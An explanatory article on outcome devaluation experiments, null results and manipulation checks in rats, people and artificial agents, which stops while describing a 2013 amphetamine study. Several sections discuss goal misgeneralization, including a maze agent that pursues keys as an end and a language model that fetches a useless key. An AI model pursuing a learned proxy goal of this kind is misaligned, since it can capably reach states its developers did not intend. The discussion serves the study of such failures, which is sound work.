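# Manipulation checks and null results in outcome devaluation experiments on artificial agents

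## What is a devaluation experiment, and what is a null result?

An outcome devaluation experiment tests why a subject performs a learned action. The subject, usually a rat or a mouse, learns that an action such as pressing a lever produces an outcome such as a food pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellet worthless or unpleasant and observes whether the subject keeps pressing. If it stops, it was evidently pressing for the pellet. Continued pressing is harder to interpret, and psychologists have usually attributed it to habit.

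Psychologists have run devaluation experiments on rats since about 1980, and later on people. Researchers have now proposed running them on artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment. Some of these agents are reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Others are language models that act through text or software tools. If an artificial agent keeps taking an action after the outcome has been devalued, a more worrying explanation than habit is that something it learned to do as a means may have become an end.

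### The three phases

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Lever pressing here is an instrumental action, meaning that the rats learned it because it produced an outcome.

Next, the experimenter devalues the food without involving the lever. One common method, which Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, is to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, a toxin that makes the animal ill, so that it becomes averse to the food. Another is to let the animal eat its fill of the food just before the test. Adams and Dickinson gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever and a control group an aversion to the free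 food, so the groups differed only in which food they had learned to dislike.

In the last phase, called an extinction test, the rats could press the lever again but got no food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Pressing had never produced this food while they disliked it, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now bad.

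That inference depends on withholding the food during the test. If the pellets still arrived, a rat that pressed out of pure habit would get a disgusting pellet after its presses and learn by trial and error to press less. Its pressing would fall much as it does in a rat that foresaw the pellet from the start, and the experimenter could not tell the two apart. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan also explain that the outcome is withheld so that the subject learns nothing new about its value during the test. However, testing without food, known as extinction, reduces pressing in every group, whether or not the outcome has lost its value. The experimenter therefore has to compare the devalued condition with a control condition instead of relying on how much any one animal presses.

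The phases carry over to artificial agents fairly directly. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent first earns rewards for its responses to cues. The experimenter then either sets the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test runs without feedback. With a simulated learner, the devaluation can be a change to one number. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, the value of consuming the outcome goes from 1 to −1 after 1 to 40 sessions of simulated lever pressing. With software, the experimenter can also switch learning off altogether before the test, which no one can do with a rat. One version of the test in the same paper does this.

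### Keys and chests

Suppose an agent is in a maze that contains keys and locked chests. Opening a chest requires a key and uses it up, and the agent receives reward only for opening chests. After enough mazes, the agent reliably collects keys. Then, in a separate phase without keys, it encounters chests that are already unlocked and finds that they no longer give any reward. Finally, it returns to a maze where it can reach keys but not chests, and the experiment tests whether it still collects the keys.

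Collecting a key corresponds to pressing the lever, and an opened chest to the pellet. What the agent should do depends on why it has been collecting keys.

The collecting may be goal-directed action, which depends on the expected outcome and its current value. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria: the behaviour reflects knowledge of what the action leads to, and the subject desires that outcome at the moment of choice. An agent that meets both picks up keys because keys open chests and chests are worth opening. Once chests are worth nothing, it should collect fewer keys than a control agent from the start of the test, before any new experience with keys could have taught it to collect fewer.

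A habit is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Here, seeing a key triggers the agent to pick it up. Devaluing the chests does not change that link, so the agent should collect as many keys as a control agent.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this idea, the cached value. Daw and colleagues use the term caching for storing a single number with an action or situation that sums up the long-run reward to expect from it. During training, the number for picking up a key rises because reward keeps following, but it doesn't encode where the reward came from. A change in what chests are worth therefore leaves the number unchanged until the agent experiences the consequences of collecting keys again or replays them from memory. Such an agent, like a habitual one, should show no difference in the extinction test. Daw and colleagues contrast caching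 with tree search, in which the agent works out the value of an action when it needs it by predicting the consequences one step at a time (key, then chest, then reward), so a change in what chests are worth immediately changes the value of picking up a key. A cached value differs slightly from a habit in the older psychology, because the agent still ranks its options by expected reward, whereas a classical habit is a bare link from situation to response. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* nevertheless counts such stored action values as one account of habit.

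Keys may also have become an intrinsic goal, something the agent pursues for its own sake. Losing the chests then removes only one of its reasons for collecting keys, so the agent should continue, though perhaps less keenly. It may do so with complete foresight, planning detours and finding new routes to keys it has never seen. An agent acting from habit would not plan this way, but the two may collect the same number of keys.

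### A means that becomes an end

The last possibility interests alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The example of keys and chests comes from their work. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from screen images in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. They then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. Occasionally it saw the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

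Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned a simple objective, which is to collect as many keys as possible and visit a chest now and then. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the same experiment to distinguish this failure from incompetence. The distinction matters in practice because a better model of the world helps an agent that plans badly for lack of one, but may only make an agent that already plans well toward the wrong goal more effective at reaching it.

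Training performance alone can hide the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two reward schemes for such mazes. The true scheme rewards only chests, so keys have only instrumental value. The proxy rewards keys as well. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues the proxy behaves almost like one that pursues the true goal. It collects keys somewhat too early but still goes on to the chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually takes long detours for keys, which delay it in reaching the chests. A developer who had seen only the first kind of maze would have little reason to suspect that the agent was pursuing the proxy.

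In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy construct a simple example in which even slightly conflating instrumental goals with terminal ones (ends in themselves) leads to severe misalignment. In their example, the error is in the reward function that people supply, whereas in the mazes the reward function was correct and the problem arose in the agent. In both cases, a means is optimized as though it were the end. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to reach very bad states, while the risk from an incompetent agent is accidents.

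In their maze experiment, the chests kept their full value and only the proportion of keys to chests changed, so it was not a devaluation experiment. Collecting surplus keys is fairly weak evidence that an agent values keys for their own sake, since an agent that had never learned to work out how many keys it needed would also collect too many. An agent that chases a picture of its own keys seems at least as likely to have a reflex for key-shaped objects as to value keys. Making the chests worthless is a stricter test, because the agent then has no instrumental reason to pick up any keys.

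The same question arises for language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal square, and it succeeded every time. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its runs. The paper conjectures that the model had learned from its training to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress this association in favour of the task in the prompt. That explanation is closer to habit than to an intrinsic goal, but a count of pickups is weak evidence for either.

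### When nothing changes

A null result is a failure to detect a difference in the action between the devalued and control conditions. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some mice had two days on the final training schedule and others had seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. Before another, it could drink as much as it liked of the other flavour, which controlled for the effect of being full. In each test, the mice could then press the lever for ten minutes without reward. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking their fill of the earned flavour than after the other flavour. The overtrained mice showed no significant difference (p = 0.63). If there were no real difference, chance alone would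 produce a gap at least as large about 63 times in 100. Manusky and colleagues interpreted this result as evidence that the overtrained mice were pressing out of habit.

Manusky and colleagues had evidence of habit besides the null result. In another test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the clock. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others, even though pressing earned them fewer drinks. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on, overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. Without such evidence, long training is a weak reason to presume habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. Bouton reports that rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and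 roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures produce habits after about 360 rewarded presses.

The usual safeguard is a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the devaluation changed the outcome's value for the subject. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, mice went straight from the extinction test to a cage with both foods, and the experimenters measured how much of each they ate. Manusky and colleagues ran their check on eight other mice, which had 90 minutes of free drinking rather than the 45 minutes used in the main experiment. Afterwards, those eight preferred the flavour they had not just been drinking. This shows that mice can tell the flavours apart and tire of one, but it does not show how tired of it any particular overtrained mouse was when it pressed.

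The agent in the maze poses the same problem. If it collects as many keys as before, the cause could be habit, a cached value or a liking for keys. But the agent may also not have registered that chests are now worthless. It may have met too few empty ones or, if it is a language model, the sentence announcing the change may have had no effect on it. It would then still value the chests and have good reason to keep collecting keys. Bouton remarks that a rat with a lever-pressing habit keeps working for a pellet it would reject if someone offered it. A rat that never acquired the aversion would press just as hard but would eat the pellet. An extinction test delivers no pellets, so it cannot reveal this difference.

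## Why can an unchecked null result not be told apart from a failed devaluation?

A devaluation changes a subject's behavior only if four things happen in order. The treatment has to reach the subject (delivery). The subject's valuation of the outcome has to change (registration). The changed valuation has to be available in the test situation (retrieval). Finally, it has to influence the subject's action (use in choice).

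In the maze of keys and chests, delivery fails if the agent opens hardly any of the worthless chests during the devaluation phase. Registration fails if it opens many of them but its estimate of a chest's worth barely changes, perhaps because it learns slowly and the phase was short. Retrieval fails if the agent has learned that chests in the devaluation room are worthless, but its old estimate returns once it is back in a maze that looks like the ones where chests always contained reward. Use in choice fails if the agent has the new valuation available but still collects keys. In all four cases, the agent picks up as many keys as a control agent does.

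Experimenters usually hope to find habit, in which the agent's valuation of the outcome changes but its actions do not. The same result can occur when the agent doesn't know which action produces which outcome, because it needs that knowledge to act on the new valuation. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which Gillan and colleagues taught patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to respond for rewards. The patients learned the responses as well as healthy participants did, but they knew less about which outcome each response earned. After hearing that some outcomes were now worthless, they more often kept responding for them. An overly strong link from cue to response could produce this pattern, but so could poor knowledge of which outcome each response earned. Similarly, an agent that never learned that keys open chests has no reason to collect fewer keys when chests lose their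 value.

If keys have become an intrinsic goal, the agent may go on collecting them even when all four links hold.

### The assumptions behind the prediction

The prediction that a goal-directed agent will collect fewer keys assumes that the new value of chests was delivered, registered and retrieved. Philosophers of science call such assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. When a prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

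The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned the auxiliary assumption that the sun had only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the prediction, they again postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly.

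If an agent is goal-directed and the devaluation worked, the agent should collect fewer keys. If it doesn't, at least one of those two assumptions is probably false. A researcher who concludes that the agent acts from habit is rejecting the first assumption without evidence that the devaluation worked. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that researchers can often find evidence that bears separately on the main hypothesis or on the auxiliary assumptions. A manipulation check provides such evidence by testing whether the devaluation worked.

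Researchers who study habits in people have disagreed over this choice. Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two foods, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the foods until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that food but the three-day group did not, which suggested that a habit had formed with practice. Three later studies found no such effect of training. In two of them, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, most participants hardly adjusted their pressing even after one day, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly.

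Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, instead attribute continued pressing to the devaluation procedure, since people who are full may keep pressing because they want the food for later. They therefore replaced the foods with pictures of gold bars and diamonds representing money, and devalued one of the two by announcing that earning it would now reduce the participant's payment. The 107 participants then pressed far less for the outcome that cost them money, whether they had trained for one day or three. This supports their explanation but does not settle the matter, because they did not run a comparison group with the original food procedure, and an explicit announcement might itself encourage people to act deliberately.

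### Why a drop in the action needs the check less

If the devalued agent does collect fewer keys than the control agent, the drop is itself evidence that the devaluation was delivered, registered, retrieved and used, because a failure at any of these steps would have left its collecting unchanged. The control condition still has to exclude other causes, such as a treatment that makes the agent less active in general. But a researcher who sees the drop has much less need for a separate check that the devaluation took effect.

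*On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates and extends a related argument that Sigall and Mills made about social psychology in 1998. When a treatment has an effect, a passed check does not rule out rival explanations, because the treatment may have changed several things at once. A failed check does not refute the favoured explanation either, because the check may be a poor measure. Sigall and Mills allowed that a check could be informative when the treatment has no effect, since it may then show that the treatment did change what it was meant to change.

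Fayant and colleagues consider this benefit fairly small and think that the drawbacks of checks usually outweigh it. That may be right when a null result just means that the researcher has to try again. But in devaluation research, a null result is often the evidence for a claim of habit, so the exception that Sigall and Mills allowed becomes the usual case.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the check matters. Suppose that, before the test, a researcher considers habit and goal-directed control equally likely and gives the devaluation a 0.6 probability of working, meaning that the changed value reaches retrieval.

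- Under habit, the test shows no difference with probability 0.95, whether or not the devaluation worked.
- Under goal-directed control, if the devaluation failed, the probability is also 0.95, because the agent still wants the outcome.
- Under goal-directed control, if the devaluation worked, the probability is only 0.10. This is the chance that the test misses a real drop, and it depends on how much data the researcher collects.

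The researcher doesn't know whether the devaluation worked, so the probability of a null under goal-directed control is an average over the two cases:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44

Statisticians call such an average a marginal likelihood. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025), which treats falsification as a matter of probability, uses it to judge a theory and its auxiliaries together as one composite model. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of habit after the null:

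(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.44) ≈ 0.68

The null result has raised the probability that the action is a habit from 0.50 to 0.68, which is a weak basis for calling it one. It has also raised the probability that the devaluation failed from 0.40 to about 0.55. A defender of goal-directed control can still attribute the null result to a failed devaluation, but that explanation is weaker the less likely a failure was beforehand.

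Suppose we add a check that 90% of effective devaluations and 10% of failed ones pass. Under habit, the probability of a null result and a passed check is 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.551. Under goal-directed control, it is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.092. The probability of habit given both results is therefore 0.551 / (0.551 + 0.092), or about 0.86. The other entries in this table are calculated the same way.

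| Probability of habit | No check | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference in the action | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| A drop in the action | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

If the manipulation check fails, a null result barely changes the probability that the agent is habitual, which ends up at 0.53. The devaluation probably did not work, so habitual and goal-directed agents should both keep responding as before, and the null result does little to tell them apart. Even if a perfect check confirmed the devaluation, a null result would raise the probability of habit only to about 0.90, because the test sometimes misses a real drop in responding.

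A passed check raises the probability of habit after a null result by about 17 percentage points, but raises the probability of goal-directed control after a drop in the action by less than 3 (bottom row). It adds little after a drop because the drop alone raises the probability that the devaluation worked from 0.60 to 0.93. If the check fails and the action drops anyway, the probability that the devaluation worked is still 0.61, so the check was probably wrong.

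### When the independence assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that a devaluation is as likely to work in a goal-directed subject as in a habitual one. This can easily be false, because the training meant to create a habit may also affect how well the devaluation works. In the experiment by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, 40 of the 52 people with three days of training clearly adjusted their pressing, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. The researchers suspect that the group with more training knew the task better and was less confused by the announcement.

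Suppose the devaluation works with probability 0.3 in goal-directed subjects and 0.6 in habitual ones. An unchecked null now raises the probability of habit only to 0.58. A null with a passed check still raises it to about 0.85, but a null with a failed check lowers it to 0.40, because a failed devaluation is now evidence of goal-directed control.

The calculation also assumes that the check's result is unrelated to behaviour in the test once we know the subject's kind of control and whether the devaluation worked. This assumption fails if the check covers only part of the chain. Suppose that in half of the failed devaluations, the subject registered the new value but did not retrieve it during the test, and that the check takes place in a setting where the subject does retrieve it. These failures pass the check 90% of the time, as often as real successes do. The probability of habit given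 a null and a passed check is then about 0.74 instead of 0.86, because the check verifies registration but not retrieval during the test.

Another assumption is that habitual and goal-directed subjects pass the check equally often. But a rat that eats from the food cup out of habit might fail a consumption test even though it has acquired the aversion.

Finally, the researcher has to know how accurate the check is, and the pass rate does not show this. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, write a check score as M = T + e, where T is the psychological state that the treatment is meant to change and e is measurement error. Researchers observe the treatment and M but never T. The same relation between treatment and M can therefore come from a strong treatment with a noisy check or a weaker treatment with a precise check.

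In the worked example, 58% of subjects pass the check. The pass rate would also be 58% if the devaluation worked 90% of the time and the check were poor, passing 60% of effective devaluations and 40% of failed ones. The probability of habit given a null result and a passed check would still be 0.86. Given a null result and a failed check, however, it would be 0.81 instead of 0.53, because the devaluation would have worked in most subjects who failed the check.

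### What a check measures

The psychologist Leon Festinger warned in 1953 that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a manipulation will succeed, a phrase Ejelöv and Luke used in the title of their 2020 evaluation of manipulation checks in social psychology. Many experimenters still assume it. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites a count by Chester and Lasko of 348 manipulations in one social psychology journal. For 48% of them, the articles offered no evidence except that the manipulation looked right, and only a third of the 348 came with a check.

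A manipulation check cannot show that devaluation worked if it measures only whether the agent took in the information. *No Harm in Checking* (2018) separates checks on whether a treatment changed the causal variable of interest from checks on whether people paid attention to the information in it. Factual manipulation checks, which ask about the content of the experiment, are of the second kind. If an agent answers "nothing" when asked what a chest is worth, it has received the announcement, but its own valuation of the chest may not have changed. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* describes the same gap in people, who may correctly recall an event that involved powerlessness without feeling powerless now.

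The gap between applying a manipulation and producing its intended effect may be wider in language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists a "manipulation-validity failure", in which a prompt shifts the model's word associations without producing the intended psychological mechanism. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that begins "Everyone agrees that...", which may elicit conformist language without creating anything like social pressure. An announcement that chests are worthless could similarly make a model write dismissively about chests while its choices stay the same. The same paper proposes varying irrelevant features, such as the prompt's formatting, alongside the manipulation. If reformatting changes the model's behaviour as much as the announcement does, the researcher has little reason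 to attribute the change to the announcement.

Fayant and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a check may respond to something that merely accompanies the intended change. This applies even after a null result. A mouse that stops drinking after 45 minutes of free access may have tired of the flavour, or it may be bloated and drowsy. Offering a second flavour helps separate these explanations, because a drowsy mouse should drink neither.

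Another safeguard is to show that the subject could have produced an effect. Schulz and Scheuber require this when they compare a trained copy of a language model with an untrained copy that reads a description of the training. A difference in behavior between the two counts as evidence only if the untrained copy has shown on a separate task that it can act on such descriptions. An experimenter who devalues a reward by announcement can take the same precaution by testing, before interpreting a null result, whether the agent changes its choices in some other task when told that a reward has lost its value.

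### When the check changes the subject

In the worked example, the check measures the subject without changing its behaviour. But Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) argue in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that a check is often a new event for the subject and can itself act as a treatment. In one experiment they describe, sorrow lowered people's reported satisfaction with life, but the effect disappeared when the researchers first asked them about their feelings, so the check produced a null result. Checks can also produce effects, as in another set of experiments where the ease of a memory task influenced later judgements only if participants had first rated how easy the task was.

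A third case shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards why a result was null. An early study found that people rate cartoons as funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication found no effect, but it added a video camera to verify that participants followed the instructions. When other researchers ran the experiment with and without a camera, the effect appeared only without one. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so the camera is still only a possible explanation for the failed replication.

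Moving the check to the end of the experiment avoids this problem but creates another. The state may have faded by then, or participants may infer it from what they have just done. For example, someone who has punished an opponent may conclude that they were angry. The timing of the check also matters in devaluation experiments. Giving an animal the pellets before the test could strengthen its aversion or remind it of the illness. An animal that has eaten its fill gets hungrier while the test runs, so a check afterwards may miss a devaluation that was effective during the test. For an artificial agent that is still learning, an offer of worthless chests before the test is more devaluation training.

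Hauser and colleagues recommend running the experiment with and without the check, for both treated and untreated subjects, which makes four groups. Few researchers vary even the timing of the check. Of 204 psychology articles with a manipulation check, 180 used a verbal one that always came at the same point. Hauser and colleagues would prefer to run the check in a pilot study. This leaves the main experiment undisturbed but does not measure the subjects whose behaviour needs explaining. The check that Manusky and colleagues ran on eight separate mice has the same limitation.

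Experimenters can avoid this choice with artificial agents because, as Schulz and Scheuber note, a trained machine can be copied exactly. An experimenter can devalue the chests for one agent, copy it, offer chests to the first copy and count the keys that the second collects. The second copy has had the same devaluation but never encounters the check. Many agents choose partly at random, so two copies can act differently on a single run, and the experimenter needs repeated runs of both.

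## How do animal experimenters check that an outcome has lost its value?

Because animals can't be copied, experimenters have to check a devaluation on other animals or test the same animals twice. They usually check the same animals after the extinction test, commonly with a consumption test or a reacquisition test. In a consumption test, the experimenter offers the food freely and measures how much the animal eats. In a reacquisition test, pressing the lever earns the food again, and the experimenter measures whether the food still keeps the animal pressing. How to interpret either result depends partly on how the experimenter devalued the food.

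### Illness and satiety

Devaluing a food by pairing it with illness takes days. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) trained rats on two levers, one for food pellets and one for a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. They then devalued one food over five two-day cycles. On one day of each cycle, a rat had 15 minutes with the food to be devalued, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made it ill. On the other day, it had 15 minutes with the other food, followed by a harmless injection of salt water. All the rats therefore had the same exposure to both foods and fell ill equally often, and differed only in which food was paired with illness. The rats had no access to the levers during these cycles.

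Letting an animal eat its fill of one food takes about an hour and makes it tire of that food more than of others, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. *Sex-biased effects of outcome devaluation* describes this devaluation as temporary and reversible, whereas an illness-induced aversion is semi-permanent.

The same paper adds that experimenters can sate an animal without moving it from the training chamber. Because satiety wears off, they can also test the same animal twice, with a different food before each test, as Manusky and colleagues did. But eating also reduces hunger in general, so the two meals have to be about equally filling.

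Devaluation by illness also relies more on the rat's memory than devaluation by satiety does. A sated rat is still full when it reaches the lever, so it needs little or no inference to know what the food is worth to it, as *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* points out. After illness, the test may come days later and in another place, so the rat has to infer the food's present value from what it remembers. Retrieval therefore has more chances to fail after illness, and some experiments suggest that a rat must also taste the food again before its pressing changes.

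Researchers often use satiety and illness-induced aversion interchangeably, but *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* describes earlier studies in which their effects differed. A cue that signals a particular food normally makes a rat press more for that food. In those studies, this boost was just as large after an illness-induced aversion, whereas satiety reduced, abolished or even reversed it.

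### Offering the food freely

Experimenters check whether a food has lost its value to a rat by measuring how much the rat eats, because a rat can't rate how pleasant the food still is, as a person can. In *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes*, half of the rats ate pellets for an hour and the other half ate sucrose. The experimenters then took the food away, gave every rat a fresh dish with 20 grams of pellets, and recorded how much it ate in ten minutes. Both groups had just eaten, so if the pellet-fed rats ate less, they had probably tired of pellets in particular.

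This check took place in a separate session, so it shows that the feeding procedure works in these animals but not that it worked on the day of the extinction test. A check directly after the extinction test, as in *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, shows whether the procedure worked that day.

With illness, the experimenter can also follow intake from one pairing to the next and continue until the animal takes very little.

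Low intake is evidence that the treatment reached the animal and that the animal now values the food less. The test involves no lever, so the animal can pass without knowing what the lever earns. The food is also present during the test, so the animal can pass even if it can't recall the food's new value when the food is absent, as a goal-directed rat must do in an extinction test.

### Letting the lever earn the food again

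A reacquisition test usually takes place a day or so after the extinction test, in the same chamber and with the same lever. Hu and colleagues gave each rat two such tests on successive days, with one lever each time. If both foods had arrived in the same tray, the devalued one might have put the rats off the other.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports one such test. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and in one session this earned them a sugar solution. Half of the rats received lithium immediately after that session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar. In the extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than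 the others, but the first action just as often.

Two days later, the sequence earned sugar again. The two groups started at similar rates, and then the immediately injected rats quickly cut back on both actions. The devaluation could therefore affect the first action once the rats received sugar, even though it had not in the extinction test.

In a reacquisition test, a goal-directed rat may press less because it knows that the food it is working for is now unpleasant. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, points out that a habitual rat may also press less, because the unpleasant food punishes each press. The fall in pressing therefore shows that the food has lost value, which is all the check is for, but not whether the action is goal-directed or habitual. Like a consumption test, it also doesn't show whether the rat could recall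 the new value before any food arrived.

### The first checked null results

Christopher Adams reported a null result of this kind in 1980. According to Nelson, the rats had five days of training with sucrose pellets. On the first day, every press earned a pellet. In the other four 30-minute sessions, a press earned one only after an unpredictable wait that averaged a minute. Adams then paired the pellets with lithium. In the extinction test, these rats pressed as much as rats without the aversion.

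On its own, the rats' continued pressing could have meant that the lithium had not worked. But when Adams made pressing earn sucrose again, the averted rats pressed far less than the controls, and they also ate far less sucrose when it was free. They had acquired the aversion, so a failure of delivery or registration could not explain why they had kept pressing.

In a second experiment, the rats could move between two distinctive chambers. Pressing a lever earned sucrose in one chamber and ordinary food pellets in the other. After Adams had given them an aversion to sucrose, the rats could easily have spent their time in the pellet chamber instead. In extinction they did not do so, and they pressed as much as before in the sucrose chamber. Their pressing fell markedly only when the lever earned sucrose again. Adams concluded that an instrumental action can be independent of the current value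 of its outcome. The checks support this conclusion, but they cannot rule out that the rats failed to recall the aversion until they encountered the sucrose again.

Adams and Dickinson found the opposite the following year, when devaluation reduced pressing. Their rats had earned 50 pellets at one per press and 50 more at an average of one per nine presses. If these rats' aversion to the earned food had been much stronger than the control rats' aversion to the free food, it might have reduced pressing for some reason unrelated to what the lever earned. The reacquisition tests ruled out this explanation by showing that the two aversions were similarly strong.

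In a 1982 experiment, Adams trained some rats with 100 rewards and others with 500, giving one reward for every press. He then gave half of each group an aversion to the food, in the training chambers so that a change of place would not interfere with the aversion. In extinction, when presses earned no food, the rats with the aversion pressed less than their controls after 100 rewards, but as much as their controls after 500. In the reacquisition test, when presses earned food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than controls after either amount of training.

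The check was especially important for the rats with 500 rewards. A rat that has safely eaten a food hundreds of times may form a weaker aversion to it, so long training could produce a null result by weakening the devaluation. The reacquisition test showed that these rats did have an aversion. The rats with 100 rewards showed that the same devaluation, in the same chambers, could reduce pressing in extinction, which the 1980 experiment had not shown. A critic who attributes the null result to a failure of retrieval would now have to argue that long training itself makes the aversion harder to recall.

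A further experiment complicated the view that the null result reflects a habit formed by repetition. Nelson describes a group of rats that received most of their food without pressing, while the levers were withdrawn. These rats had as much experience of the food as a long-trained group but as few rewarded presses as a briefly trained one. Devaluation had no effect on their pressing in extinction either, so experience of the food, and not just practice at pressing, seems to contribute to the null result.

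### A check that shows no further drop

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared two ways of scheduling rewards. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of presses, so a rat that presses faster earns more. On an interval schedule, a press earns a reward only once some time has passed, so pressing faster gains the rat little. The rats had just two sessions on their schedule, with 30 rewards in each. The researchers matched some groups for the chance that a press would be rewarded and others for the time between rewards. With either kind of matching, the ratio-trained rats pressed less than their controls in extinction after devaluation, but the interval-trained rats did not.

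The researchers then let pressing deliver the devalued food. The interval-trained rats did not press significantly less than they had in extinction, when pressing delivered nothing. If the food had become disgusting and each delivery punished a press, they should have pressed less.

The devaluation may have worked despite this result. A food can stop rewarding an action without punishing it, and rats would then press the lever about as often as they do when no food arrives. Comparing them with control rats that still like the food can reveal this, because the controls' pressing should recover once the lever earns the food again. A reacquisition test without these controls could easily miss a devaluation that had made the food worthless but not unpleasant.

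### One null result, two devaluations

Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, used both satiety and illness to devalue an outcome in the same 20 rats. The rats chose between a lever that gave them water sweetened with saccharin and one that gave them an injection of cocaine, and they chose the cocaine only about 27% of the time. Earlier studies had found that rats choosing between two rewards usually remain goal-directed, so a null result here would be surprising, and a failed devaluation would be an obvious explanation.

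In the satiety test, ten rats could drink saccharin for 30 minutes and drank 18.1 ml on average, while the other ten had water. All the rats then had ten minutes with both levers, but pressing them produced no rewards. Both groups pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, and the size of this preference did not differ between them. Afterwards, every rat could drink saccharin for 30 minutes. The rats that had already had saccharin drank less than they had before the test, and less than the rats that had started with water.

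One weakness of this check is that none of the rats were thirsty, so the control group may have drunk little water and had more room for saccharin afterwards. Devaluing the saccharin through illness avoids this problem, because the animals are no fuller than usual when they reach the lever. The researchers later used lithium to make both groups ill on three occasions, one group after saccharin and the other after water. Saccharin intake fell from 26.9 ml on the first occasion to 4.3 ml on the last. In another extinction test at least two days after the last injection, the devaluation again had no detectable effect on the rats' use of the levers. Immediately afterwards, the rats that had been made ill after saccharin drank far less of it than the controls.

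The researchers had evidence of the aversion from both before and after the extinction test, so it almost certainly did not fade in between. All of the drinking took place outside the lever chamber, so the aversion might not have carried over to the chamber, but Vandaele and colleagues think this unlikely because it had carried over in similar studies.

### When the two checks disagree

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, Nelson and Killcross (2013) gave 32 rats amphetamine every day for a week, a treatment that leads rats to form habits unusually early. The rats then learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before each training session, half received eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and half received salt water. After training, the researchers paired the drink with lithium for half of the rats in each drug group.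 The rats then had an extinction test, a reacquisition test and a consumption test on three successive days, without any drug.

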